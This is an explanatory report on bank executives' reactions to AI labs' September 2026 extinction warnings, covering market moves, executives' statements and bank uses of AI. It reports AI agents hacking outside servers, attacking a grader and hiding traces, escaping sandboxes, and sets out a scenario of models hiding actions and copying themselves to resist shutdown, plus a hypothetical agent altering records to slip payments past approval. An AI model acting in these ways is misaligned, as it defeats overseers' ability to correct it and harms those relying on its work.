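# How banks responded to the AI existential-risk warnings of September 2026

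## The warnings of September 2026 and the fall in AI stocks

In September 2026 senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models in the world, said publicly that the technology could escape human control. Some of them said it could kill everyone. The fear is old. In ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga cites the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. This time the warnings came from people building the systems, and on a single day the heads of both companies called for slower progress. AI stocks fell when markets next opened. Banks, which buy and use these companies' models, acknowledged the alarm and carried on. The trade newspaper American Banker reported on 29 September that they were as enthusiastic as before about using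 AI to cut costs and raise efficiency.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A deployer is an organisation that uses a lab's AI models in its work, as the banks in this report do. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction.

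### From Altman's interview to Coxon's resignation

AI agents had already caused security breaches over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about the products customers get. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 staff at AI labs asked for the means to slow development if necessary, because the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

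The September statements began at OpenAI. On 3 September, *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) presented a conversation with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as part of a wider warning that AI systems would behave more ominously within weeks or months. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled a night in 2023 when early results persuaded him that he would live to see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for it. He also says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it must, but cannot solve the problem alone. *OpenAI lays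 out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's statement that its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026)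 reports his complaint that Anthropic races to build superintelligence first because it thinks itself the only responsible lab.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, added that concern among employees increased with seniority. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed all three statements the next morning. Coxon also had support from outside the company. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the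 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop.

These statements differ in what they forecast and over what period. Coxon's horizon is about four years and Hubinger's is ten, while Christiano was talking about loss of control, which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore them, because the speakers see models that the public does not. They also wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's "very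 near term".

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

The most detailed statement of the month was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that labs must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. This reversed his position from January, when, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he called AI an existential risk but held that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would press on regardless.

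Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, by his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as models improve. The danger he attached a date to is therefore an attack on the network that banks and everyone else run on, which is short of extinction.

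His remedy has three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
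3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

None of this means halting training. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. The three steps are for labs and governments, not for the companies that use AI.

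Amodei's plan mentions banking only as a precedent, comparing his evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf attacked that comparison in Tech Policy Press' *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that the law requires bank supervision and backs it with heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited in by a lab can only do what the lab allows. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf's own precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron. His objection is good against the voluntary version of the plan's first step, but weaker against the version Amodei wants governments to impose on other labs.

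Altman replied in a post the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026), and he promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, also backed the essay, Le Grand Continent reported within hours. In an interview published a few days later, Altman insisted that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

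### How self-improvement could lead to loss of control

The argument behind these statements runs roughly as follows.

1. A lab sets AI agents to do the research that goes into its next model.
2. The next model is a better researcher, so the one after it arrives sooner. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Four generations then fit into less than two years.
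3. Human checking does not speed up at the same rate. If a proper examination takes four months each time, then by the third generation it takes longer than building the model did. A lab with competitors has to choose between waiting and going ahead without knowing quite what it has made.
4. At some point a model gets through whose aims differ from those its makers intended. It need not be hostile. It may simply pursue a high score on its task by means that nobody wanted.
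5. If that model is capable enough, it prevents people from correcting it, for example by hiding what it does or by running copies of itself on computers that it has broken into. Humans can then no longer switch it off. Whether they survive depends on what it goes on to do.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The labs themselves report that the first is under way. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of the fourth, including the attack on the grader, and Le Grand Continent adds that the agents hid their traces. The second and third steps are forecasts. A shortage of computing power, for example, could hold back research even with more agents, and AI might speed up the checking too. Nothing like the fifth has happened. A sceptic can accept everything observed so far and still doubt the conclusion, but he has to say which step he expects to fail.

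ABC News distinguishes this group of disaster scenarios from a second, in which a hostile state or criminals deliberately use AI to do great harm. These scenarios don't require AI to improve itself or be misaligned.

### The market on 14 September

The essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors did not trade on it until Monday the 14th. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) gives the closing figures for the main US indices and some sectors. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices for single companies from late that morning, and some may have changed by the close.

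| Index or share | Move on 14 September | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56%, to 26,186 | Close | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 | −0.48%, to 7,620 | Close | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.67% | Close | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.79% | Close | Xinhua |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Nvidia | more than −3% | Morning | Roytburg |
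| Intel, AMD, Marvell | −5% to −6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Amazon | about −1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Meta | about +1.4% | Morning | Roytburg |

The fall was steep for chipmakers but slight for the market as a whole. Investors were pricing in slower AI progress, not the end of the world, and it is not obvious how they could price in the latter. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why a slowdown would affect technology companies differently. Nvidia depends on other companies' spending on data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google do that spending, and if progress slows they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own. Luria doubted that any slowdown was real, though, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they're not actually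 slowing down." Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause to catch up.

Investors also had worries besides AI that Monday. Oil stood above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Nobody knows how much of the day's fall was due to Amodei, although the split between chipmakers' shares and those of their customers looks like an effect of the talk of a slowdown.

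Bank shares did not stand out that day. The S&P 500's financial sector, which includes banks, was not among the two best or two worst sectors in Xinhua's account, so it must have moved somewhere between a fall of 1.44% and a rise of 1.35%. The prospect of higher interest rates alone could explain a change of that size.

### The charge that the labs were selling something

According to VandeHei and Allen, critics of Anthropic and OpenAI responded that the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and inviting regulation that would protect them as the dominant firms.

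The first half does not fit the facts well. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks still worked there and could still gain from one. A claim that a company's product could end the world does advertise the product's power, but a promise to build more slowly is not an obvious way to please investors. At about the same time, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had put off its stock-market listing to 2027.

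Karpf, writing for Tech Policy Press, believes Amodei is sincere but finds that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, which would like the government to require its rivals to do the testing it already does. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own listing, planned for the autumn. A lab can be sincere about a danger and still favour the rules that burden it least. This is a reason to treat the proposed remedies with care, but it has little bearing on whether the danger exists.

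### What a lab decides and what a deployer decides

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, but he still rejected a pause. If such limits slowed the labs, banks that buy from them would wait longer for new models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

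All of this concerns the labs, which decide what to train, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release the result. A deployer gets a finished model under contract and decides which tasks to give it, which data and systems it may access, and who checks its output. If a bank gave up AI altogether, it would protect itself against errors and misconduct by its own agents, but the danger that Coxon described would remain, because it arises inside the labs. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still in internal testing, and no customer had it.

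The separation is not complete, since deployers' fees help pay for the race. Amodei blames commercial incentives for making the risks more acute. In the sequel he says Anthropic gets rival labs to copy its safety practices through its recruits, who tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He mentions in passing that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A large bank choosing between labs could apply that kind of pressure, though he does not ask banks to do so.

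## What bank executives said, and whether their reasons hold

Nathan Place covered the banks' response in two reports for American Banker. The first, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears* (Place, 2026), came out on 14 September, the Monday when chipmakers' shares fell. Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, and Mark Wiedman, president of PNC, another large US bank, acknowledged the public's alarm at AI's rapid advance and said their banks were working to control the risks. The newspaper summed this up as a call for "caution and calm".

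In acknowledging that the public is alarmed, the two men neither agreed with the public nor called it foolish, so it would be wrong to report that they dismissed the warnings. "The risks" is also a vague phrase. A bank can do a lot about an AI agent that might pay the wrong person, but almost nothing directly about a lab losing control of a model, which is what worried Coxon and Amodei.

### Who was listening

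Wiedman very probably made his remarks at an investor conference. PNC (2026) had announced two weeks earlier that he and the chief financial officer, Robert Reilly, would discuss "business performance and strategy" at noon on 14 September at the Barclays Global Financial Services Conference in New York. Bank shareholders and their advisers attend such events to hear about profits.

It is uncertain whether Moynihan spoke at the same conference. *Brian Moynihan*, a profile on the website CEOInterviews.AI, places his remarks on AI in "September appearances", in which he also discussed inflation and interest rates. He said that Erica, the bank's AI assistant, had 20 million users and that the bank was working with AI providers on safety protocols. He stressed that humans should still authorise movements of money. The site uses AI to help write its summaries from interview transcripts, so the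 profile is decent evidence of what he talked about but poor evidence of his exact words.

Keeping a human in the loop here means that software may prepare a payment but a person has to approve it, which an examiner could check. The remark about providers is vaguer but more relevant to the September warnings, because it concerns companies outside the bank. The protocols may govern only how a lab's model connects to the bank's systems, in which case they too are about how the bank uses AI. If they also cover how the lab tests a model before selling it, Bank of America is already applying a little of the customer pressure that Amodei would later mention in passing.

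### As enthusiastic as before

By 29 September Place had written a broader story, *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it* (Place, 2026), which contrasted an American public that had "soured on AI" with banks whose approach was "still full steam ahead". American Banker filed the article under Bank of America, PNC and Citizens Financial, a large regional bank, but that isn't evidence of what executives at Citizens think about extinction. In June they had spoken about a different threat. CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026) lists them among the executives who doubted that customers' AI agents would move savings between banks in search of higher interest.

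The newspaper called the whole industry "enthusiastic", and the word fits what several banks did around that time. On 28 September, *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work* (Estrada, 2026) described the bank's plans to have AI take over the manual side of managing companies' cash. Three days later, *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Barclays expected half its software developers to be using Anthropic's coding agent by the end of the year. By mid-October, Bank of America was planning to double its AI budget for 2027, according to *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (PYMNTS, 2026). Large companies settle budgets and software contracts over months, so some of this must have been under way before Coxon resigned, but the warnings did not stop it.

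Moynihan's position has a longer record. CIO Dive reported that at an investor day in November 2025 he said the bank was using AI to build a competitive "moat" and intended to go on leading. In July 2026, in *Bank of America's Moynihan touts 'good economics' of AI* (Crosman, 2026), he and his colleagues credited AI with growth in revenue and productivity. Bank executives had also combined enthusiasm with an admission of risk before September. American Banker's *'AI is our friend'* describes bank chief executives conceding on their April earnings calls that new models could make cyberattacks worse, while most of them continued to lean heavily on the technology.

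The talk of extinction was not new to bank executives either. Capital Brief reports that in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Any bank that bought a lab's models in 2024 or 2025 did so after that statement was public. The September warnings added nearer dates, a resignation and a call to slow down. A banker who had discounted the 2023 statement would have needed to find those additions persuasive to change course, and three weeks is a short time for a bank to do that.

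### Did any banker dissent?

No bank seems to have announced that it was slowing down because of the warnings. The closest thing to open dissent came from Jay Collins, a senior banker at Citi, who fears for capitalism, according to *A top Citi banker warns AI could mean a 'tragic end'*, an undated news summary that deserves little weight. He expects AI and robots to concentrate wealth in the top tenth of the population, lower the value of labour and make central banks' tools less effective, and he sees redistribution and social safety nets as the response. His concern is different from the existential risk in the warnings, because those remedies are for a world in which humans are still in charge.

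Bankers do speak up about AI when their own systems are the target. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the first version of its Claude Mythos family of models because of its hacking ability. *BofA's Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026) records a Bloomberg Television interview in which Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said that such tools meant "a big change in the amount of work" on vulnerabilities and in how fast a bank has to fix them. He added, "We are all working hard on it." So Moynihan does not regard all talk of AI danger as hype, and the danger he took seriously in that interview was one his own staff could do something about.

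On 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned, American Banker published an opinion piece by James "Chip" Mahan, the founder of Live Oak Bank. Mahan (2026) argued in *As banks' AI use evolves, core truths about the business still apply* that AI would change how banks operate, but that they would still need to care for employees, customers and shareholders. He may well have written it before the resignation, so it cannot count as a reply.

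In the trade press, GlobalCapital's undated column *It's time to get deadly serious about AI* took the other side, urging people in capital markets to make the debate over rapid AI progress a priority. The columnist granted that safety researchers might be caught up in groupthink and that human-level AI might be decades off, but thought the way to answer the forecasts was to criticise them specifically, whatever the forecasters' motives. A bank's assurance that it is controlling its risks offers no such criticism.

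### What such statements show about belief

Suppose one chief executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks his bank can do nothing about it, while another puts the chance at zero. Asked about AI at an investor conference, both will probably say that the bank is controlling the risks. Suppose the first is 80% likely to give this answer and the second 90% likely (both numbers are invented). A listener who hears it then learns almost nothing about what the speaker believes. If he started out thinking he was equally likely to be hearing either executive, he should now think it 47% likely that he heard the worried one, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) is about 0.47.

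Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because he gave up shares by leaving, which he would have had little reason to do if he did not believe the warning. No banker has given up anything comparable, either to support the warning or to dismiss it. Bank executives may be more afraid in private than in public, as Coxon said lab executives were, but nobody has come forward to say so.

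Investor events encourage executives to answer questions about threats briskly. At a Morgan Stanley conference in June, PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, laughed at a question about AI agents moving customers' deposits, according to Banking Dive. The consulting firm McKinsey had warned of this in April. Demchak may have been right, and CeFPro reports that he argued open banking, the sharing of customers' account data with other firms, would matter more. But he had a reason to laugh whether or not he was worried, because a bank's shares would fall if its president told investors that it might lose deposits. The acknowledgement of public alarm in September was sober by comparison.

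Moynihan's remarks on jobs show how narrow a reassurance can be. According to The Star's *Job cuts driven by AI are rising on Wall Street* (2026), he volunteered in a television interview around the turn of the year that he would tell his 210,000 employees "You don't have to worry" about AI, because it was "not a threat to their jobs". Less than four months later, reporting a quarterly profit of $8.6 billion, he credited technology with removing 1,000 positions. Small (2026) reports in *Bank of America’s CEO Told Employees ‘You Don’t Have to Worry’* that the bank did this by not replacing people who left. The two statements are strictly compatible, since positions could be removed this way without anyone losing a job they held, but many employees will have heard a broader promise. Similarly, a promise to control "the risks" may cover only those that a bank's own risk department handles.

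*Brian Moynihan isn't so worried about an AI jobs bloodbath* (Pringle, 2026) gives some evidence of how Moynihan thinks about alarming forecasts in general. The article, published in February, reports that he answered predictions of mass unemployment by recalling a 1960s theory that computers would eliminate all management roles, which they did not. He could sincerely take the same view of Amodei's warnings, but the comparison works better for jobs than for extinction. People would remember if computers had eliminated managers, whereas nobody would be left to remember an extinction. Any past forecast of extinction that people can look back on must therefore have failed, whether or not the next one is right. Those failures are still a reason to trust forecasters less, but they cannot show that extinction will not happen.

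Executives' statements to investors are better evidence on narrower matters. US securities law punishes materially false statements to shareholders, so a claim that people authorise payments carries some weight, though budgets carry more. Bank of America's plan to double its AI spending suggests that its leaders expect the spending to pay off and do not think the next few years are so dangerous that planning is pointless. It does not show how likely they think losing control of AI is, or whether they have ever tried to estimate it.

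### Four reasons for carrying on

We can't know what the executives believed, so it is more useful to ask whether carrying on was reasonable. There are four arguments that it was. Bankers have stated only part of them, and the rest is a reconstruction of what a thoughtful banker could say.

| Reason for carrying on | Who has given it |
|---|---|
| The warnings concern building stronger models, not using existing ones | Reconstruction |
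| A bank can control its own use of AI | Moynihan and Wiedman, September 2026 |
| If one bank abstained, the risk would be no lower and the bank would lose business | The risk half is a reconstruction; Moynihan implied the business half in November 2025 |
| The labs asked for slower development, not for customers to stop | Reconstruction |

### Building stronger models and using existing ones

The closest published version of this argument is in *AI Is Proliferating. So Are Questions About How It Is Working*, which the journalists Kutler and Weldon (2026) wrote in July for an association of risk managers. They distinguish the "theoretical, futuristic dimension" of superintelligence from AI as "a real, everyday business proposition".

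This reading of the warnings is largely accurate. Pachocki and Amodei were worried about models that help build their successors, which happens in labs. Barclays uses Anthropic's Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), and sorting email does not make Claude better at AI research. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Banks could not have prevented that escape by refusing to use AI for their correspondence.

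But the set of "existing models" keeps changing. One model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was already on sale, though it was running with some guardrails off. No bank has promised to keep to the models it has now, and each time it buys a newer one, it can truthfully say that it is only using what exists. After two years of this, it will be running the models that Amodei was worried about in 2026.

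Meanwhile the agents are getting more to do. In June, Anthropic's head of banking told a summit in New York that the future lay in agents that operate autonomously alongside employees (Ni, 2026, *'Stop prompting, start delegating'*). A model has many more ways to cause trouble when it has access to the bank's software and instructions to finish a task without asking than when it only drafts replies for a clerk to read.

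A bank can answer that it decides afresh about every model and can wait some months while others find the faults. That policy is sensible and would fix most of the argument's weaknesses. It would not protect against a model that behaves well during testing and badly later, a possibility alignment researchers fear, because waiting only gives such a model a longer record of good behaviour. The argument therefore justifies using today's models for today's tasks, but not a standing plan to adopt each new model as soon as it is available, and a doubled budget looks more like such a plan.

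### Whether a bank can control its own use

The two executives gave this reason, and banks can point to decisions that show they can set limits and enforce them. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said in one week of October that outside AI agents could not move customers' money.

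A bank has more trouble controlling the agents it has let in itself. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Galletti (2026) pointed out in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can open a vulnerability by pursuing its assigned goal in an unexpected way, that staff may not notice at the time, and that the harm can compound while the agent keeps working.

A hypothetical case shows how this can get round a human in the loop. A bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of supplier invoices, some of which have failed because the supplier's bank details do not match the bank's records. The agent discovers that it has permission to edit the records, and changes them to match the invoices. A clerk then approves the payments, which now look correct, but one of the invoices is forged. The clerk authorised the movement of money, as Moynihan's rule requires, but no human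 saw the agent's earlier decision to change the records. A bank that foresees this problem can limit what the agent can edit as well as what it can pay. It will get little help from Washington. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

A bank that controlled its own agents perfectly would still be exposed to other people's agents. The swarm in Amodei's essay takes over computers across the internet, which would include the phones on which customers approve payments and the cloud servers that banks rent. Controlling its own agents also would not protect a bank from losses that AI could cause on its loans. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025), a paper for a workshop of the European Systemic Risk Board, works through four scenarios for the speed and ability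 of AI. In the moderate scenario, the main concern is market manipulation with faked video and audio. In the fast one, it is borrowers who cannot repay because they have lost their jobs or their firms have failed.

Banks can reply that giving up AI would not protect them from any of this either, and might make it worse. If attackers have models that find software flaws quickly, a bank probably needs similar models to find the flaws first. Moynihan's comment on Mythos, about how fast a bank must now repair its vulnerabilities, supports this. This is a good argument for using AI in defence, but not for using it in client emails or treasury work, which need their own reasons.

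So Moynihan and Wiedman's assurance is a fair answer to a customer who wonders whether the bank's AI will lose his money, but it does not answer Coxon.

### Whether one bank's abstention would matter

Moynihan's moat metaphor implies that a bank without AI would be at a competitive disadvantage. Jane Fraser, the chief executive of Citi, sees the contest similarly. TNW (2026) paraphrases her as saying that a bank wins by outgrowing whatever threatens it. Surveys confirm that many bankers fear falling behind. None of the executives is on record making the other part of the argument, that abstaining from AI would do nothing to reduce the danger of extinction. That part is the one that matters morally, because lost business would be a poor excuse if abstaining did reduce the danger.

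The obvious objection is that banks help fund AI development, since labs train models with money from customers and investors. PYMNTS reported that by November, the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 were Anthropic customers. Anthropic went public that month and raised $107.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever.

One bank could affect only a small part of that. Moynihan put the cost of Bank of America's 130 to 140 AI projects at $400 million. Even if all of it went to Anthropic, which it certainly does not, it would be less than 0.4% of what Anthropic raised from investors in a single sale. This comparison somewhat understates the bank's effect, because investors pay for expected revenue. Each dollar of dependable yearly income therefore adds many dollars to the company's value, and a famous bank on the customer list helps to win other customers. But even if the effect were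 ten times larger, it would still be small.

Even a small effect matters, however, when the stakes are this large. If one bank's withdrawal lowered the probability of human extinction by one in ten million, it would save about 800 of the eight billion people alive, in expectation. No bank would defend killing 800 people on the ground that its competitors were doing the same. But the one-in-ten-million figure is invented, and the bank's best reply is that nobody knows the size of the effect, or even its direction. The labs would hardly notice losing one customer, and if they did, a less careful rival might benefit. A bank that left Anthropic for a less cautious lab could easily do harm, and one that left all the labs would also give up whatever influence it had.

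Each of the ten largest banks can reason this way and be right about itself, but losing all ten as customers would hurt a lab. The four firms that barred outside agents from moving money did so within a week of one another, which suggests that large banks can reach a common position quickly when their own business is at stake, whether or not they consulted one another. A joint refusal to buy from the labs could get them into trouble with antitrust law. They would run less risk if each decided separately to ask for something before signing a contract, such as proof that outside evaluators have the access that Altman and Amodei promised them in September.

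A bank could put questions to its supplier and lose almost no business, and that option weakens the argument more than the sums do. One bank's abstention would probably achieve nothing, and it is reasonable not to abstain, but abstaining and carrying on as before are not the only choices.

### What the labs asked for

The labs did not ask their customers to stop using their models, so a bank that kept using Claude after Amodei's essay was not ignoring a request.

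But the labs were selling to these customers, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to tell banks to stop using its models even if it had thought they should. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that using them is safe. In June, one of its executives had even advised banks to "stop prompting, start delegating." Hubinger, who worked for the same company, said in September that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These statements are consistent, because the agents on sale are not superintelligent, but a banker who heard both could understandably conclude that the danger was someone else's responsibility.

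People with nothing to sell are more reliable sources here, and they support the banks. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause, and they too direct that demand first at the labs, not at the labs' customers. The banks have therefore read the warnings correctly on this point, even though that reading also suits them.

The request for slower development is directed partly at governments, and banks have a good deal of influence with them. If a law slowed the AI labs, the main effect on a bank would be a longer wait for its next upgrade. Fear of losing business is a fair reason for a bank not to give up AI on its own, but it is no reason to oppose such a law, because every competitor would face the same delay.

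## What banks use AI for and what they say it saves

On 14 September, Brian Moynihan told the Barclays conference that Bank of America's 130 to 140 AI projects cost $400 million and brought a "benefit" of $800 million, according to *listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls* (Maricic, 2026). American Banker reported the same day that he had acknowledged the public's alarm about AI.

No time period is given for either figure. If the bank spends the $400 million once and gains $800 million every year, the projects are highly profitable. If both are yearly sums, the projects are still profitable, but the bank has to keep earning the benefit to cover the recurring cost. "Benefit" is also a broader term than "saving" and can include extra revenue, prevented fraud and avoided hiring.

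"AI" is also a broad term. In November 2025, Moynihan said the bank had 270 AI and machine-learning models and that some of them had halved its rate of fraud losses, CIO Dive reported. A fraud model typically scores each payment for how unusual it is for that customer, and the bank holds the most unusual ones until the customer or an employee confirms them. Banks had software like this long before ChatGPT and can run it without buying anything from an AI lab, so a bank could refuse to use any frontier model and still keep some of its best returns on AI.

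### Writing software

Some of the most specific claims for generative AI, which produces text, code or other content on request, concern programming. A coding assistant suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. A coding agent carries out a longer instruction, such as adding a question to a loan application form. It finds the files that need changing, edits them, runs the tests and returns the result. People still decide what the system should do, and a careful bank has a programmer read the changes before they go live.

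Bank of America has 18,000 developers using AI coding tools. In November 2025 its technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, said the tools had raised productivity by 20% in the parts of the work where developers used them. On its January 2026 earnings call, the bank claimed a 30% gain in coding efficiency, according to StatementDog's *美國銀行 (BAC) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The Stack's *Bank of America CEO says AI "saves" 2,000 coding jobs* reports that chief executive Brian Moynihan said the tools saved the work of about 2,000 people.

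These figures are consistent with each other. Two thousand people are 11% of 18,000. A programmer who works 30% faster takes 23% less time to do the same job. The overall saving is 11% if the tools speed up about half of a developer's work and the rest is meetings, design and finding out what users want.

Gopalkrishnan told investors that the bank would reinvest the gain in new growth programmes the following year, so the same programmers would write more software and the bank would not be paying 2,000 fewer of them. That raises efficiency without cutting costs, and whether it was worth the money depends on what the extra software earns.

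### Customer service

Bank of America's main AI tool is Erica, the assistant in its mobile app. It answers banking questions, warns customers when their spending changes and points out when a merchant may have charged them twice. Fortune (2025) reports more than 58 million interactions a month, and over three billion since its launch in 2018. The bank also reported a 60% fall in service calls, which it attributed to AI. Employees handle the remaining calls, which are probably harder on average because software can answer the easy questions.

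American Banker's *'Revenue opportunities everywhere'* cites Gopalkrishnan as saying that Erica does the work of 11,000 call-centre staff. If 11,000 people handled 58 million interactions a month, each would handle about 5,300, or roughly 250 every working day. That is one every two minutes for eight hours without a break. Hardly anyone could keep that up by phone, so the bank has presumably assumed that many of the interactions would never have become calls. This is sensible, because few customers would ring up to ask whether their spending had changed, but it means the 11,000 figure depends on a guess about how many people would have phoned.

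The number of interactions is a poor measure of an assistant's usefulness. According to StatementDog's summary of the January call, an analyst asked why interactions with Erica had fallen. The bank replied that customers had switched to automatic alerts, which give them the information they want before they ask.

Wells Fargo executives say that software now reroutes or answers all types of calls from credit card customers, according to The Star.

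### Back-office processing

In a bank's back office, which customers do not see, tens of thousands of employees fill out paperwork to comply with laws and regulations. AI software there typically reads a document, picks out the names, dates and amounts, and compares them with the bank's records and rules. If everything matches, the case goes through; otherwise, an employee looks at it.

Citi pays Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for software that reads legal documents, approves account openings, sends invoices for trades and organises sensitive customer data. At Wells Fargo, AI instantly writes memos on whether a borrower is likely to repay. A lending officer can start from the memo, but the bank stays as safe as before only if the officer also checks the accounts behind it.

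It is unclear how much Citi gains from AI. The bank has pledged to cut its workforce by 20,000 as part of what one executive called a "productivity and efficiency journey", which could mean new software, a reorganisation or simply doing less. The Star gives no figure for the share of the cuts due to AI. The people who left included scores of employees in Citi's "AI Champions and Accelerators" programme, who had been persuading colleagues to use AI while also doing their ordinary jobs.

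### Assistants for staff

In July Moynihan told investors that more than 200,000 Bank of America employees were actively using AI and typed more than 400,000 prompts (questions or instructions to a model) a day, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Bank of America Corp Earnings Call* (2026). That is about two prompts per person per day, so either most employees use the tools only occasionally, or a minority use them heavily and the rest hardly at all.

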